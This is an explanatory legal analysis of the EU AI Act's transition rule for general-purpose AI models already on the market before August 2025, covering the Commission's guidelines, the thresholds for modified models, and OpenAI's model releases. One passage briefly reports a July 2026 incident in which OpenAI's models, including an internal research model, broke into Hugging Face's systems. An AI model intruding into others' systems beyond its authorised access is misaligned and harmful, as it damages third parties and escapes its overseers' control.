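# The EU AI Act's transition rule for general-purpose AI models already on the market

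## What the rule says and which models it covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply at different times. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The duties in that chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025.

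By then companies were already offering many such models in Europe, and the third paragraph of *Article 111* of the Act sets a transition rule for them. Providers of models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with the Act by 2 August 2027. Under the Act, a provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A provider that first released a model in the EU on 1 August 2025 has two years to meet the requirements, while a competitor that released a near-identical model the next day had to meet them immediately. This report calls models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 "older models" and the rest "new models".

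### The duties at stake

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without a numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025; "the Guidelines") provide one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for counting training computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is a rule of thumb. For example, a model trained with ten times that much computation only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition because it does one narrow task.

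Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has, in outline, these duties:

- Technical documentation, under Article 53(1)(a), on how the provider trained and tested the model, including the computing resources and energy it used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can ask to see it.
- Information for companies that build products on the model, under Article 53(1)(b), so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties under the Act.
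- A policy for complying with EU copyright law, under Article 53(1)(c), which includes finding and respecting rights holders' reservations against the use of their work.
- A public summary of the content used for training, under Article 53(1)(d), on a template from the AI Office.
- For providers based outside the EU, an authorised representative inside it, under Article 54. The provider must appoint one before it places the model on the market.

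The Act places further obligations on providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is in this category once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with methods that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites easier access to chemical or biological weapons as an example of a systemic risk.

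Providers of open-source models do not have to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, since open weights reveal little about what went into the training. To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

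The transition rule matters most to the provider of a large, older, closed model, who still has to meet every obligation on the list. The rule postpones only two documents for the provider of a small open-source model from 2024.

### Three dates and two kinds of delay

| Date | New models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply, from the day of release | Two years to comply begin |
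| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties, with fines | Still within the two years |
| 2 August 2027 | No change | Providers must comply |

The middle row causes most of the confusion. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Commission had no power to investigate or fine providers of general-purpose AI models. That year is easy to confuse with the grace period in Article 111(3), which still had another year to run for older models when the Commission's powers took effect. The headline of *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) added that "the grace period is over", which was true of the year without enforcement but not of the Article 111(3) period. The headline of *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) was more precise, because enforceability is what changed that day.

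The two delays work differently. During the year without enforcement, the European Commission could not penalise providers, but their duties still applied, as it states explicitly in the Guidelines. For example, a company that released a new model in November 2025 without publishing a training-data summary would have been in breach from that day, even though nobody could fine it yet. A customer building a product on that model would already have been entitled to the documentation. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could enforce against any such provider that was still not fully compliant.

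Article 111(3) postpones the compliance deadline itself. A company that released its model in November 2024 and has published no summary will not be late until August 2027. A customer building on that model cannot yet use the Act to demand the documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that summarises the timetable, states that these providers must comply by 2 August 2027. That is the plain reading of the rule, though the phrase "take the necessary steps" might mean that providers should be visibly working towards compliance before the deadline.

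A law-firm post on LexBlog shows how easily the date the duties start to apply can be confused with the date they become enforceable. It says the rules become enforceable for new models in August 2026 and for existing models in August 2027. Both dates are correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the duties have applied to older models since 2025 and that these models are only exempt from fines for longer.

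In the first year, the Commission could already decide which new models carried systemic risk, and providers already had to notify it of such models. It was lenient during that year, mostly towards companies that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document setting out ways to meet the duties. According to the European Commission's FAQ, if a signatory had not put every commitment into effect at once, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith. This leniency was a matter of policy and ended in August 2026, whereas the two-year period for older models is set by the statute.

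The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act's regime for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products. It rewrote the second paragraph of Article 111 and added a fourth, but did not change the third, which contains the transition rule, or the 2 August 2025 start date for general-purpose models.

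Under paragraph 2, a high-risk system already in use before its rules start to apply generally stays exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. This grandfathering (exempting what already exists from a new rule) has no general end date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Paragraph 3, by contrast, sets a fixed end date for everyone and has no clause about design changes, so it is important to determine when a later release is still the same model.

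Paragraph 4 concerns AI systems, the finished products built around models. The Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that runs a chatbot on an older model therefore has one deadline for the chatbot, which has already passed, and another for the model.

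The August 2027 date is easy to overlook even in official material. The timeline graphic in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only the national AI test environments that each member state should have running by 2 August 2027.

### When a model counts as "placed on the market"

Whether Article 111(3) covers a model depends on when the model was placed on the market. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

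The word "first" means that a model has one fixed placing date. If a start-up launches an app in 2026 on a model that was already available in the EU in 2024, the model still counts as an older model. The definition also covers free chatbots and free downloads, because it includes the words "free of charge". The market is the EU's, wherever the provider has its offices.

In the Guidelines the European Commission lists ways in which this first supply can happen. The provider may:

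- offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call it;
- upload it to a public repository for download;
- offer it through a cloud service, or copy it onto a customer's own machines;
- build it into a chatbot on the web or an app in an app store.

The last example on the Commission's list is a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model counts as placed on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's earlier questions and answers make an exception for purely internal use, but only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not carry systemic risk. The largest models therefore do not qualify for the exception.

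In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. The paper follows a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that existed only inside the company.

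Internal use could also help a company under the transition rule. If essential internal use is a form of placing on the market, a company that was already using an unreleased model that way in July 2025 could claim that the model is an older one, with the later deadline. The company would presumably need good records to prove it. The Guidelines do not address this argument, and it is hard to say how the Commission would receive it.

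### Three cases near the line

**A model goes on sale in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU in September.** It is a new model because the American launch does not count. It was first supplied on the EU market in September, and the provider had to comply fully from that day. If the company had also put the weights on a public download site open to European users in July, that upload would probably count as placing the model on the EU market, which could change the answer.

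**When a model reaches Europe inside another company's product**, the date it was placed on the market depends on where the developer first supplied it. If the developer supplied the model to a German software firm in June 2025 and the firm launched its product that November, the model was placed on the market in June and is an older model. If the firm was instead Korean, received the model in Korea in June and brought its product to the EU in November, then on the European Commission's reading the model entered the EU market with the product in November and is therefore new.

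The Korean version also raises the question of who has to comply. Normally the developer is the provider, even though it never sold anything in Europe itself. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The company that brings the product to Europe then becomes the provider and takes on the duties for a model it did not train. Since such a model is new, that company does not get the two-year period to find out what went into it.

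**A model that was fully trained but not yet released on 2 August 2025** is a new model, unless the internal-use argument above applies. The training date doesn't matter, which can feel harsh on a company that had collected its data and finished training before any of the duties applied. The Commission recognised this difficulty and, in the Guidelines, asked providers in this position to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration to companies that had never before placed a model with systemic risk on the market. It did not offer these providers the 2027 date, which the wording of the article would hardly have allowed. If the unreleased model was large enough to carry systemic risk, the provider was expected to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025.

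### How far the Guidelines can be trusted

Several of these answers come from the Guidelines, which do not bind providers. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began, after a month of public consultation that spring. In the opening pages, the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says that each case needs its own assessment and that it may amend or withdraw the Guidelines.

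The Guidelines are still influential in practice. The Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, so no national regulator can apply a different interpretation, and the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. A provider that disagrees may ignore them, but it risks having to defend its own interpretation before the Court.

Some of the Commission's answers are more likely than others to survive review by the Court. The definition in Article 3 almost directly implies that an American launch does not count and that an unreleased model is not yet on the market, so the Court seems unlikely to decide otherwise. The treatment of a model that arrives inside a foreign product is less secure, because the Commission relies on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, and, where that does not settle the question, on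 its stated aim that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply. The rule on essential internal use also relies on a recital. A company whose claim to the 2027 deadline depends on either point has the Commission's opinion to support it but no court judgment.

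## Why existing models were given two more years

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so it needed no transition rule for them. The Commission wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how rules for these models were added later. Slovenia raised the question in November 2021 while chairing the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, and France took it further in 2022. By the end of that year the governments had agreed on some duties. In June 2023 the European Parliament added its own regime for "foundation models", its term for roughly the same thing. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had warned about the gap in the proposal in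 August 2021, so his account is not neutral.

The proposal had an article on AI already in use, then numbered Article 83. Its two paragraphs covered the EU's own large IT systems and high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the amendments of 14 June 2023, rewrote both paragraphs, mostly to make them stricter. For example, it replaced an open-ended exemption for the EU's IT systems with a four-year deadline, but it added nothing on foundation models to the article. If that text had become law, the courts might have had to decide whether the new duties applied at once to models already on sale.

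Parliament and the Council then had to merge their positions, and the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) contains a first attempt from 28 November. A later draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) of 6 December, has five articles on how to classify the models, what their providers must do and how codes of practice work. None deals with models already on sale. Someone may still have suggested a transition by then, because the natural place for one was Article 83.

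The final round of talks ran from 6 to 8 December 2023, and the clause was in the text by 26 January 2024. In the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Council's presidency told the governments that providers of existing models would have two years from the day the duties began (three years from the Act's entry into force), "irrespective of whether there is a substantial modification or not". The presidency listed the first year without fines separately, as an "additional grace period", so the negotiators evidently knew they were granting two different delays.

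The January 2024 wording is almost identical to today's paragraph 3, with placeholders for the dates. The clause had its present number by March, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) flagged it in a footnote.

### The missing reason

The presidency's note contains no reason for the clause. The recitals, where EU lawmakers normally explain themselves, don't supply one either. Three of them deal with timing:

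- In the European Commission's *Recital 177*, on its AI Act website, lawmakers justify sparing older high-risk systems. They cite legal certainty, time for companies to adapt and the need to avoid disrupting the market. General-purpose models do not come up.
- Recital 178 encourages providers of high-risk systems to comply early of their own accord.
- The European Commission's *Recital 179* concerns the start dates. Lawmakers brought the general-purpose duties forward to August 2025, a year ahead of most of the Act, because of the "rapid pace of technological advancements and adoption" of these models.

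The recitals of the 2026 amending law give reasons for the changes to paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 111 but not for paragraph 3, so the purpose of paragraph 3 has to be inferred. Lawmakers may have had the reasons in recital 177 in mind for models as well, though recital 179 is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Lawmakers brought the duties forward because companies were adopting these models so fast, yet they gave two more years to the models that companies had already adopted.

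### The case for the rule

The most direct published defence comes from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, whose *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) calls paragraph 3 "a sensible provision" because providers need a lot of time and effort to work out which models the duties cover and then to comply. The fuller case below rests on four premises, only some of which have a named advocate.

The first premise is that **a provider cannot easily redo past training**. It can write a copyright policy in a few weeks, but it can't gather its data differently without retraining the model. The Commission accepts this point and spares providers of older models from retraining in its Guidelines. But most of the duties don't require retraining. A provider can document, test and secure a finished model, and appoint a representative for it. The copyright policy is the main duty that bears on how the provider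 collected its data. The premise therefore supports a narrow exemption from redoing old work, which lawmakers could have written into the Act directly. It is a much weaker reason for delaying the paperwork until 2027.

**Records of old training data may be missing**, because no EU rule in 2022 required developers to keep the records that the Act now calls for. The negotiators wanted the public training-data summary to be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main datasets, and a company should be able to name those even if its records are poor. The technical documentation is harder to produce. The December 2023 draft already asked for the key design choices and the reasoning behind them, which a provider may struggle to reconstruct once the engineers have left. But a delay does not recover lost records, and more engineers may leave during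 the extra two years. The argument is also much weaker for a model trained in early 2025, when the Act had been public for months.

The third premise concerns **the products built on these models**. If a provider withdrew an older model rather than comply, every chatbot and app that relied on it would need a replacement. Simmons & Simmons stresses that many businesses, including small ones, depend on general-purpose models and modified versions of them. One objection is that providers would not have had to withdraw models in August 2025, because the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year. But the firm's argument about modified models suggests that private parties could sue over non-compliance from the first day, though it's hard to say how serious that threat was. A better objection is that the rule also disadvantages the businesses that rely on older models, because they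 cannot yet demand documentation on them.

Finally, **EU law disfavours retroactive burdens**. Simmons & Simmons appeals to legal certainty as a principle of EU law, though mainly to argue that modified versions of older models should share the later deadline. Lawmakers could choose to give existing models extra time, as paragraph 3 does, but the principle probably didn't require them to. EU courts generally refuse to let a law take effect before its publication, but they are much more willing to let a new law govern the future effects of an existing situation. A duty to document a model that is still on sale looks like the second kind.

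### Two objections to the rule as a whole

The usual argument for the extra time is that providers did not know what to prepare for, even though lawmakers published the Act on 12 July 2024, more than a year before the cut-off. In the December 2023 draft, the codes of practice were due nine months before the duties applied. The final Act cut this to three months, which made them due on 2 May 2025. The Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began, and the Guidelines followed eight days later. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) cites both as examples of guidance that arrived late or very close to a deadline.

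This reply is correct about the dates, but its reasoning applies equally to new models. A company that released a new model in August 2025 had the same 23 days with the Code and got no extra time. If late guidance was the problem, the remedy would have been to postpone the duties for everyone.

The other objection is that a fixed cut-off rewards a company for releasing a model just before it. A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 could gain two years to comply by releasing it a few weeks early, and the date had been public for a year. Any rule with a cut-off date creates some incentive of this kind. Lawmakers could have used the start of training instead, but outsiders usually can't observe a training run the way they can a release. How much a company gains from an early release depends partly on whether it can keep building on that model and still use the later deadline.

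There is little published criticism of paragraph 3, and these objections have no prominent advocate. Uuk mentions the 2027 date without comment, even though his institute campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI. Slaughter and May lists five challenges for AI providers without mentioning the clause. Simmons & Simmons does criticize the clause, but on the grounds that it might turn out to be too narrow.

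### How paragraph 3 differs from its neighbours

The four paragraphs of *Article 111* use quite different methods:

| Paragraph | What it covers | Must be on the market before | Does a significant design change end the relief? | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI components of the EU's large IT systems | 2 August 2027 | No | 31 December 2030 |
| 2 | Other high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Yes | None, except 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities |
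| 3 | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No | 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Systems that generate synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | No | 2 December 2026, for marking output |

Paragraph 2 can be far more generous than paragraph 3. Suppose a firm sells a high-risk hiring tool to one private employer in November 2027. In recital 39 of the amending law, lawmakers explain that this single unit is enough to let the firm keep selling the same tool to other private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The firm can do so indefinitely, but must comply in full if it significantly changes the design.

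The deadline for an older general-purpose model applies even if the provider never changes the model again. A large update in 2026 does not bring the deadline forward, provided the result still counts as the same model.

The remark about substantial modification in the January 2024 note suggests that the negotiators deliberately chose not to let design changes end the two years early. They may also have lacked a ready-made test for such changes. According to recital 177, the Act uses "substantial modification" only for high-risk systems, so a rule for models would have needed its own definition. The remark could mean that an unchanged model must still comply by 2027 or that a changed one keeps its two years, and both readings seem right. A presidency's note to governments doesn't bind a court, but it is decent evidence of what the negotiators thought they had agreed.

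Paragraph 4 gave providers of older generative systems only four months. Lawmakers explained in recital 38 that they needed time to adapt "without disrupting the market", which is close to the usual argument for paragraph 3. One plausible reason for the shorter period is that marking applies only to a system's future output, so the provider doesn't have to reconstruct anything about how it trained the underlying model.

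### Calls for delay in 2025 and the amending law of 2026

In the summer of 2025 there was a push to postpone the general-purpose duties for everyone. Simmons & Simmons reported on 1 July that member states and EU institutions were discussing a postponement, which the firm supported. It argued that companies could not finish their checks by 2 August because the Code and the Guidelines were still unpublished, and that a later start would be consistent with enforcement being a year away. The firm treated paragraph 3 as the fallback if postponement failed.

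Efforts to postpone the duties failed. EU Reporter (2025) reported three days after the deadline that the duties applied from 2 August. A delay would mainly have helped providers of new models, since providers of older models already had one. It would not automatically have brought more models under the transition rule, because paragraph 3 sets the cutoff at a fixed calendar date rather than the day the duties start.

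The delay that lawmakers granted in 2026 was for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the main requirements for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also tied the cut-off in paragraph 2 to these new dates. Paragraph 3 is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces word for word.

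Lawmakers justified delaying the high-risk rules largely by citing the lack of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. General-purpose models had no standards either, and the European Parliament's research service noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not requested any. But the Commission could point providers of these models to the Code of Practice as a substitute, and its AI Office was already supervising them, so the case for giving them more time was weaker.

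The amending law changed the order of the deadlines. Originally, the deadline for providers of older models fell a year after most of the high-risk rules began to apply. It now falls four months before the first of those rules applies.

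## When a later release is still the same model

As the European Commission reads the rule, a company that released a model just before the cut-off can keep building on it and still use the later deadline. In Section 2.2 of the Guidelines, the Commission starts a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider, or a contractor working on its behalf, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release.

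In Section 5.3, the Commission applies this to the transition rule, adding that Article 111(3) covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Suppose a company finished a pre-training run in 2024 and released a model built on it in the EU in March 2025. In May 2026 it trains that model further on mathematics and code, and releases the much stronger result under a new name. Under the Commission's test, the new release is still the 2025 model, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply for both releases.

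The transition rule covers a later release only if some release built on the same training run reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, because Article 111(3) depends on when the provider placed the model on the market, not when it trained the model. A company that starts a new pre-training run has a new model, even if it keeps the old name and customers notice no difference.

The broad concept of a model has strict as well as lenient effects. A provider has to keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing the risks. These duties already apply to each update of a new model, while updates of an older model fall under a deadline that is still to come.

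Treating a later release as the same model could matter a lot near the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose an older model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its provider adds 4 × 10^24 in 2026, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission tells providers to track training computation throughout a model's lifecycle and to notify it when they cross the threshold. But Article 111(3) doesn't distinguish between obligations when it postpones them for older models, so the duty to notify would seem to wait until August 2027 as well. The Guidelines don't cover this case.

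### Why the Commission chose a broad test, and where it blurs

The Commission says that companies develop models through an "iterative and interlinked process", which makes it hard to tell when a changed model counts as a new one. It mentions distillation (training one model on another's output), quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely) and merging the weights of several models. A provider may take these steps many times between two releases. If each step created a new model, the provider could need dozens of sets of documents for one product.

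The start of a pre-training run is a clearer test, but the same techniques can make it hard to apply. If a company merges the weights of an older model with those of a model it trained in 2026, the result comes from two pre-training runs, and the Guidelines don't explain which one counts. The test is also hard to apply to distillation. A small model trained on an older model's output may have had its own large pre-training run, which suggests it is a new model, but the Commission treats distillation as one way a provider develops a single model.

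A third difficulty is that the Guidelines set no limit on how much computation a provider can add to a model before its lifecycle starts again. A company might take the weights of an older model and train them on as much data as it used the first time. Because this training builds on the original run, the result looks like the same model. But the training could also fit the Commission's description of a large pre-training run, in which case a new lifecycle would begin.

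There is also a legal objection based on Recital 97, which says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models" and doesn't limit this to modifications by outsiders. The Commission quotes the recital in Section 3.2, on changes by other companies, but not in Section 2.2. The recital is compatible with the broad test, since "may" doesn't mean that every modification creates a new model. But it is hard to reconcile with a rule under which the provider's own modifications never create one, however large they are.

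The Council presidency's January 2024 remark about substantial modification supports the Commission's position only if the modified model is still the same model, which is the point in dispute. A provider that relies on the broad test for a major release has the regulator's support, but a court could disagree.

### The stricter test of April 2025

Three months earlier, in April 2025, the AI Office had read recital 97 the opposite way. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* distinguished between "distinct models" and versions of the same model. A second large pre-training run would create a distinct model, as would a large enough modification by the same provider.

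The AI Office set the threshold for a distinct model at a third of the computation that brings a model into the relevant category. For the ordinary duties this was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because the proposed threshold for a general-purpose model was then 10^22. For the systemic-risk duties it was about 3 × 10^24. The same update could therefore count as a distinct model for the training-data summary but not for the risk assessment.

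These limits were fixed amounts, so they would have been extremely strict for large models. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the lower limit is one ten-thousandth of the original computation, and many routine updates would probably have exceeded it. The section on the transition rule also didn't yet contain the sentence about the entire lifecycle, so such an update after 2 August 2025 would apparently have created a new model, and the provider would have had to meet the ordinary duties immediately.

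The AI Office had warned that this part of its approach was especially likely to change. In July the Commission dropped the limits on a provider's own modifications but kept a version of them for modifications by anyone else.

### When another company changes the model

A downstream modifier is a company other than the original provider that changes a model, for example by training it further. Under Section 3.2 of the Guidelines, it becomes a provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission assumes such an effect when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

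The threshold is relative because, under a fixed limit, the same modification could exceed the limit for a large model but not for a small one. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, so training on the same extra data takes more computation with a larger model. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold for now.

A modifier may not know how much computation the original took. If it can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fallback applies:

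- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a model with systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is not.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on limited duties. Its documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary have to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative in the EU. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

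The Guidelines don't expressly say whether a modified version of an older model shares the later deadline, but the answer follows fairly directly from the rest of the text. The modifier is the provider of the modified model, so Article 111(3) doesn't apply if the modifier first places that model on the market after 2 August 2025.

The table compares what happens when different companies take an older model, which its provider trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and train it further after the cut-off. The results for April 2025 assume that a distinct model would have lost the benefit of the transition rule.

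| Who trains it further, and by how much | April 2025 paper | July 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, 10^24 FLOP | New model for the ordinary duties only | Same model, until August 2027 |
| The provider, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | New model for all duties | Same model, until August 2027 |
| An outsider, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Becomes a provider | No provider duties if it knows or can estimate the original figure; otherwise becomes a provider |
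| An outsider, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Becomes a provider | Becomes a provider, with duties at once |

In the last row, a third of the original computation is 10^25 FLOP, and the outsider's addition exceeds that threshold. The outsider has to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties immediately, while the original provider, which added considerably more, has until August 2027. The third row shows a smaller oddity, where an outsider that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP is well below the true threshold but above the fallback, so it can become a provider because it doesn't know the original figure.

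The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by saying that so much extra training should change a model significantly. That must be equally true when the original provider does the training. Responsibility better explains why the original provider and outsiders are treated differently. The original provider already answers for the model's whole lifecycle, but it can't foresee how an outsider's changes will affect the systemic risk. This works well for new models, because some company always has to assess the changed model, but it leaves a gap for older ones, whose providers don't have to answer for their updates until August 2027.

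Whether a fine-tuned model is still the same model also depends on who counts as the modifier. Many companies fine-tune models through the developer's API without holding the weights. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. A bank that fine-tunes an older model this way might therefore not count as the modifier. If the developer counts as the modifier instead, the fine-tuned model stays within the older model's lifecycle.

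### What Simmons & Simmons asked for

On 1 July 2025, 17 days before the Guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons argued that every modified version of an older model should get the same transition as the original, whoever modified it. The firm thought it would be "farcical" if changing a few parameters triggered duties when the original model had none. It also expected any line between minor and substantial changes to be arbitrary and hard for downstream companies to apply.

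The firm's most practical argument was that nobody can meaningfully explain a change to an architecture that no regulatory document describes. A modifier is supposed to describe how its version differs from the original, but the original provider may not have to document the model for another two years. The firm added that compliance costs would fall on small businesses and discourage them from adapting models, and that claimants could sue a modifier while the original provider was still protected.

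The Commission gave providers everything the firm wanted, because the transition covers a provider's modifications to its own model, whatever their size. Most downstream companies did better than the firm had asked, because a company whose modification falls below the threshold doesn't become a provider and so has no provider duties to postpone. This resolves the case of a change to a few parameters and most of the concern about small businesses.

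Modifiers above the Commission's threshold, however, don't share the transition. They can still document their own training data and methods, and the documentation duties don't require them to reconstruct the original model. The systemic-risk duties are harder to limit to the modification, because the outsider in the example above has to assess the risks of a model whose provider may not yet have published anything about it under the Act. I expect few companies to be in this position, since 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is itself more than the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

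### OpenAI's releases

A version number is a poor guide to whether a release is a new model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the company placed the model on the EU market on 11 December 2025 and did not make it by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states the same, with a date of 23 April 2026. By OpenAI's account, both are new models, although their names could suggest updates of GPT-5, and neither gets the two-year transition period.

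OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which closely follows the Commission's concept. OpenAI doesn't list those releases, so a reader can't tell from the summaries alone whether a later model belongs to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or neither.

In the GPT-5.2 summary, OpenAI says it generated some of the training data with GPT-5 and with models from the GPT-4 family, but it still describes GPT-5.2 as independent of any prior model. So at least in OpenAI's view, distillation (learning partly from another model's output) doesn't make the new model a modification of the other one.

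GPT-5 is a harder case. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If no model from the same pre-training run had been released in the EU before, GPT-5 is a new model and the duties applied from the first day. If OpenAI was already selling a model from that run in Europe, GPT-5 counts as an older model and the deadline is August 2027. GPT-5.1 has the same status as GPT-5 if the two share a run. GPT-5.2 doesn't help determine that status, because OpenAI says it isn't a modification of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

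It remains unclear how OpenAI and the AI Office classify these two models. OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, says that the company publishes summaries for its general-purpose models, but its explanatory text doesn't discuss the status of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the think tank Open Future, treats GPT-5 as subject to the new duties and notes that it came out just after they took effect. Under the Commission's test, the release date alone doesn't prove that the duties apply.

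A missing training-data summary does not prove that a release is still the same model as an earlier one, because the company may just be late in publishing it. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI had not published any summary that followed the official template as of March 2026. GPT-5.2 had been on the market for almost three months by then, and OpenAI's later summary treats it as a new model.

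Outside trackers can't supply the missing information. *GPAI Training Transparency*, kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists the summaries the lab has found and the models it thinks should have one. In December 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were on neither list. The lab may regard them as older models, or it may not have assessed them.

### Are GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol one model?

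In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released three models under the name GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna. The AI Accountability Lab found a public summary only for Luna. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) suggests that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol, unless the differences are large enough to make it a separate model. The lab plans to treat such cases as separate models in future, partly because it believes both models carry systemic risk.

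The lab's reasoning doesn't quite match the Guidelines. Under Section 2.2, the test for two releases from the same provider is whether they share a large pre-training run, however much they differ. Two releases with systemic risk can still be one model. Luna also seems an unlikely base for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places Luna roughly at the level of the earlier "nano" models, the smallest in the GPT-5 families, and Sol costs five times as much per token as Luna. If one came from the other, OpenAI more likely distilled Luna from Sol.

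OpenAI's public documents don't show whether Sol and Luna came from the same training run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes their training data in a single passage, which would fit either one run or two runs on similar data. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Whether Sol and Luna share a training run mostly affects whether one summary is enough for both. It probably doesn't affect the deadline. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) records Luna as a new model rather than a fine-tuned one, so if Sol shares its run, Sol is new as well. If Sol has its own run, it would be an older model only if OpenAI had released something from that run in the EU before August 2025.

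### Who can check the claim

Critics rightly say that outsiders can't see which training run a release came from. The AI Accountability Lab complains that many providers name one model in a summary without naming the derivatives the summary also covers, and that Google publishes a single document for a whole family of models. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often reveal important differences, including when each model was placed on the market.

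The Commission was trying to solve a different problem. Model development is continuous, and although outsiders could easily check a test based on names or release dates, providers could easily manipulate it because they choose both. The stricter test of April 2025 wouldn't have helped outsiders much either, because they can't measure how much computation went into an update or identify the training run behind it.

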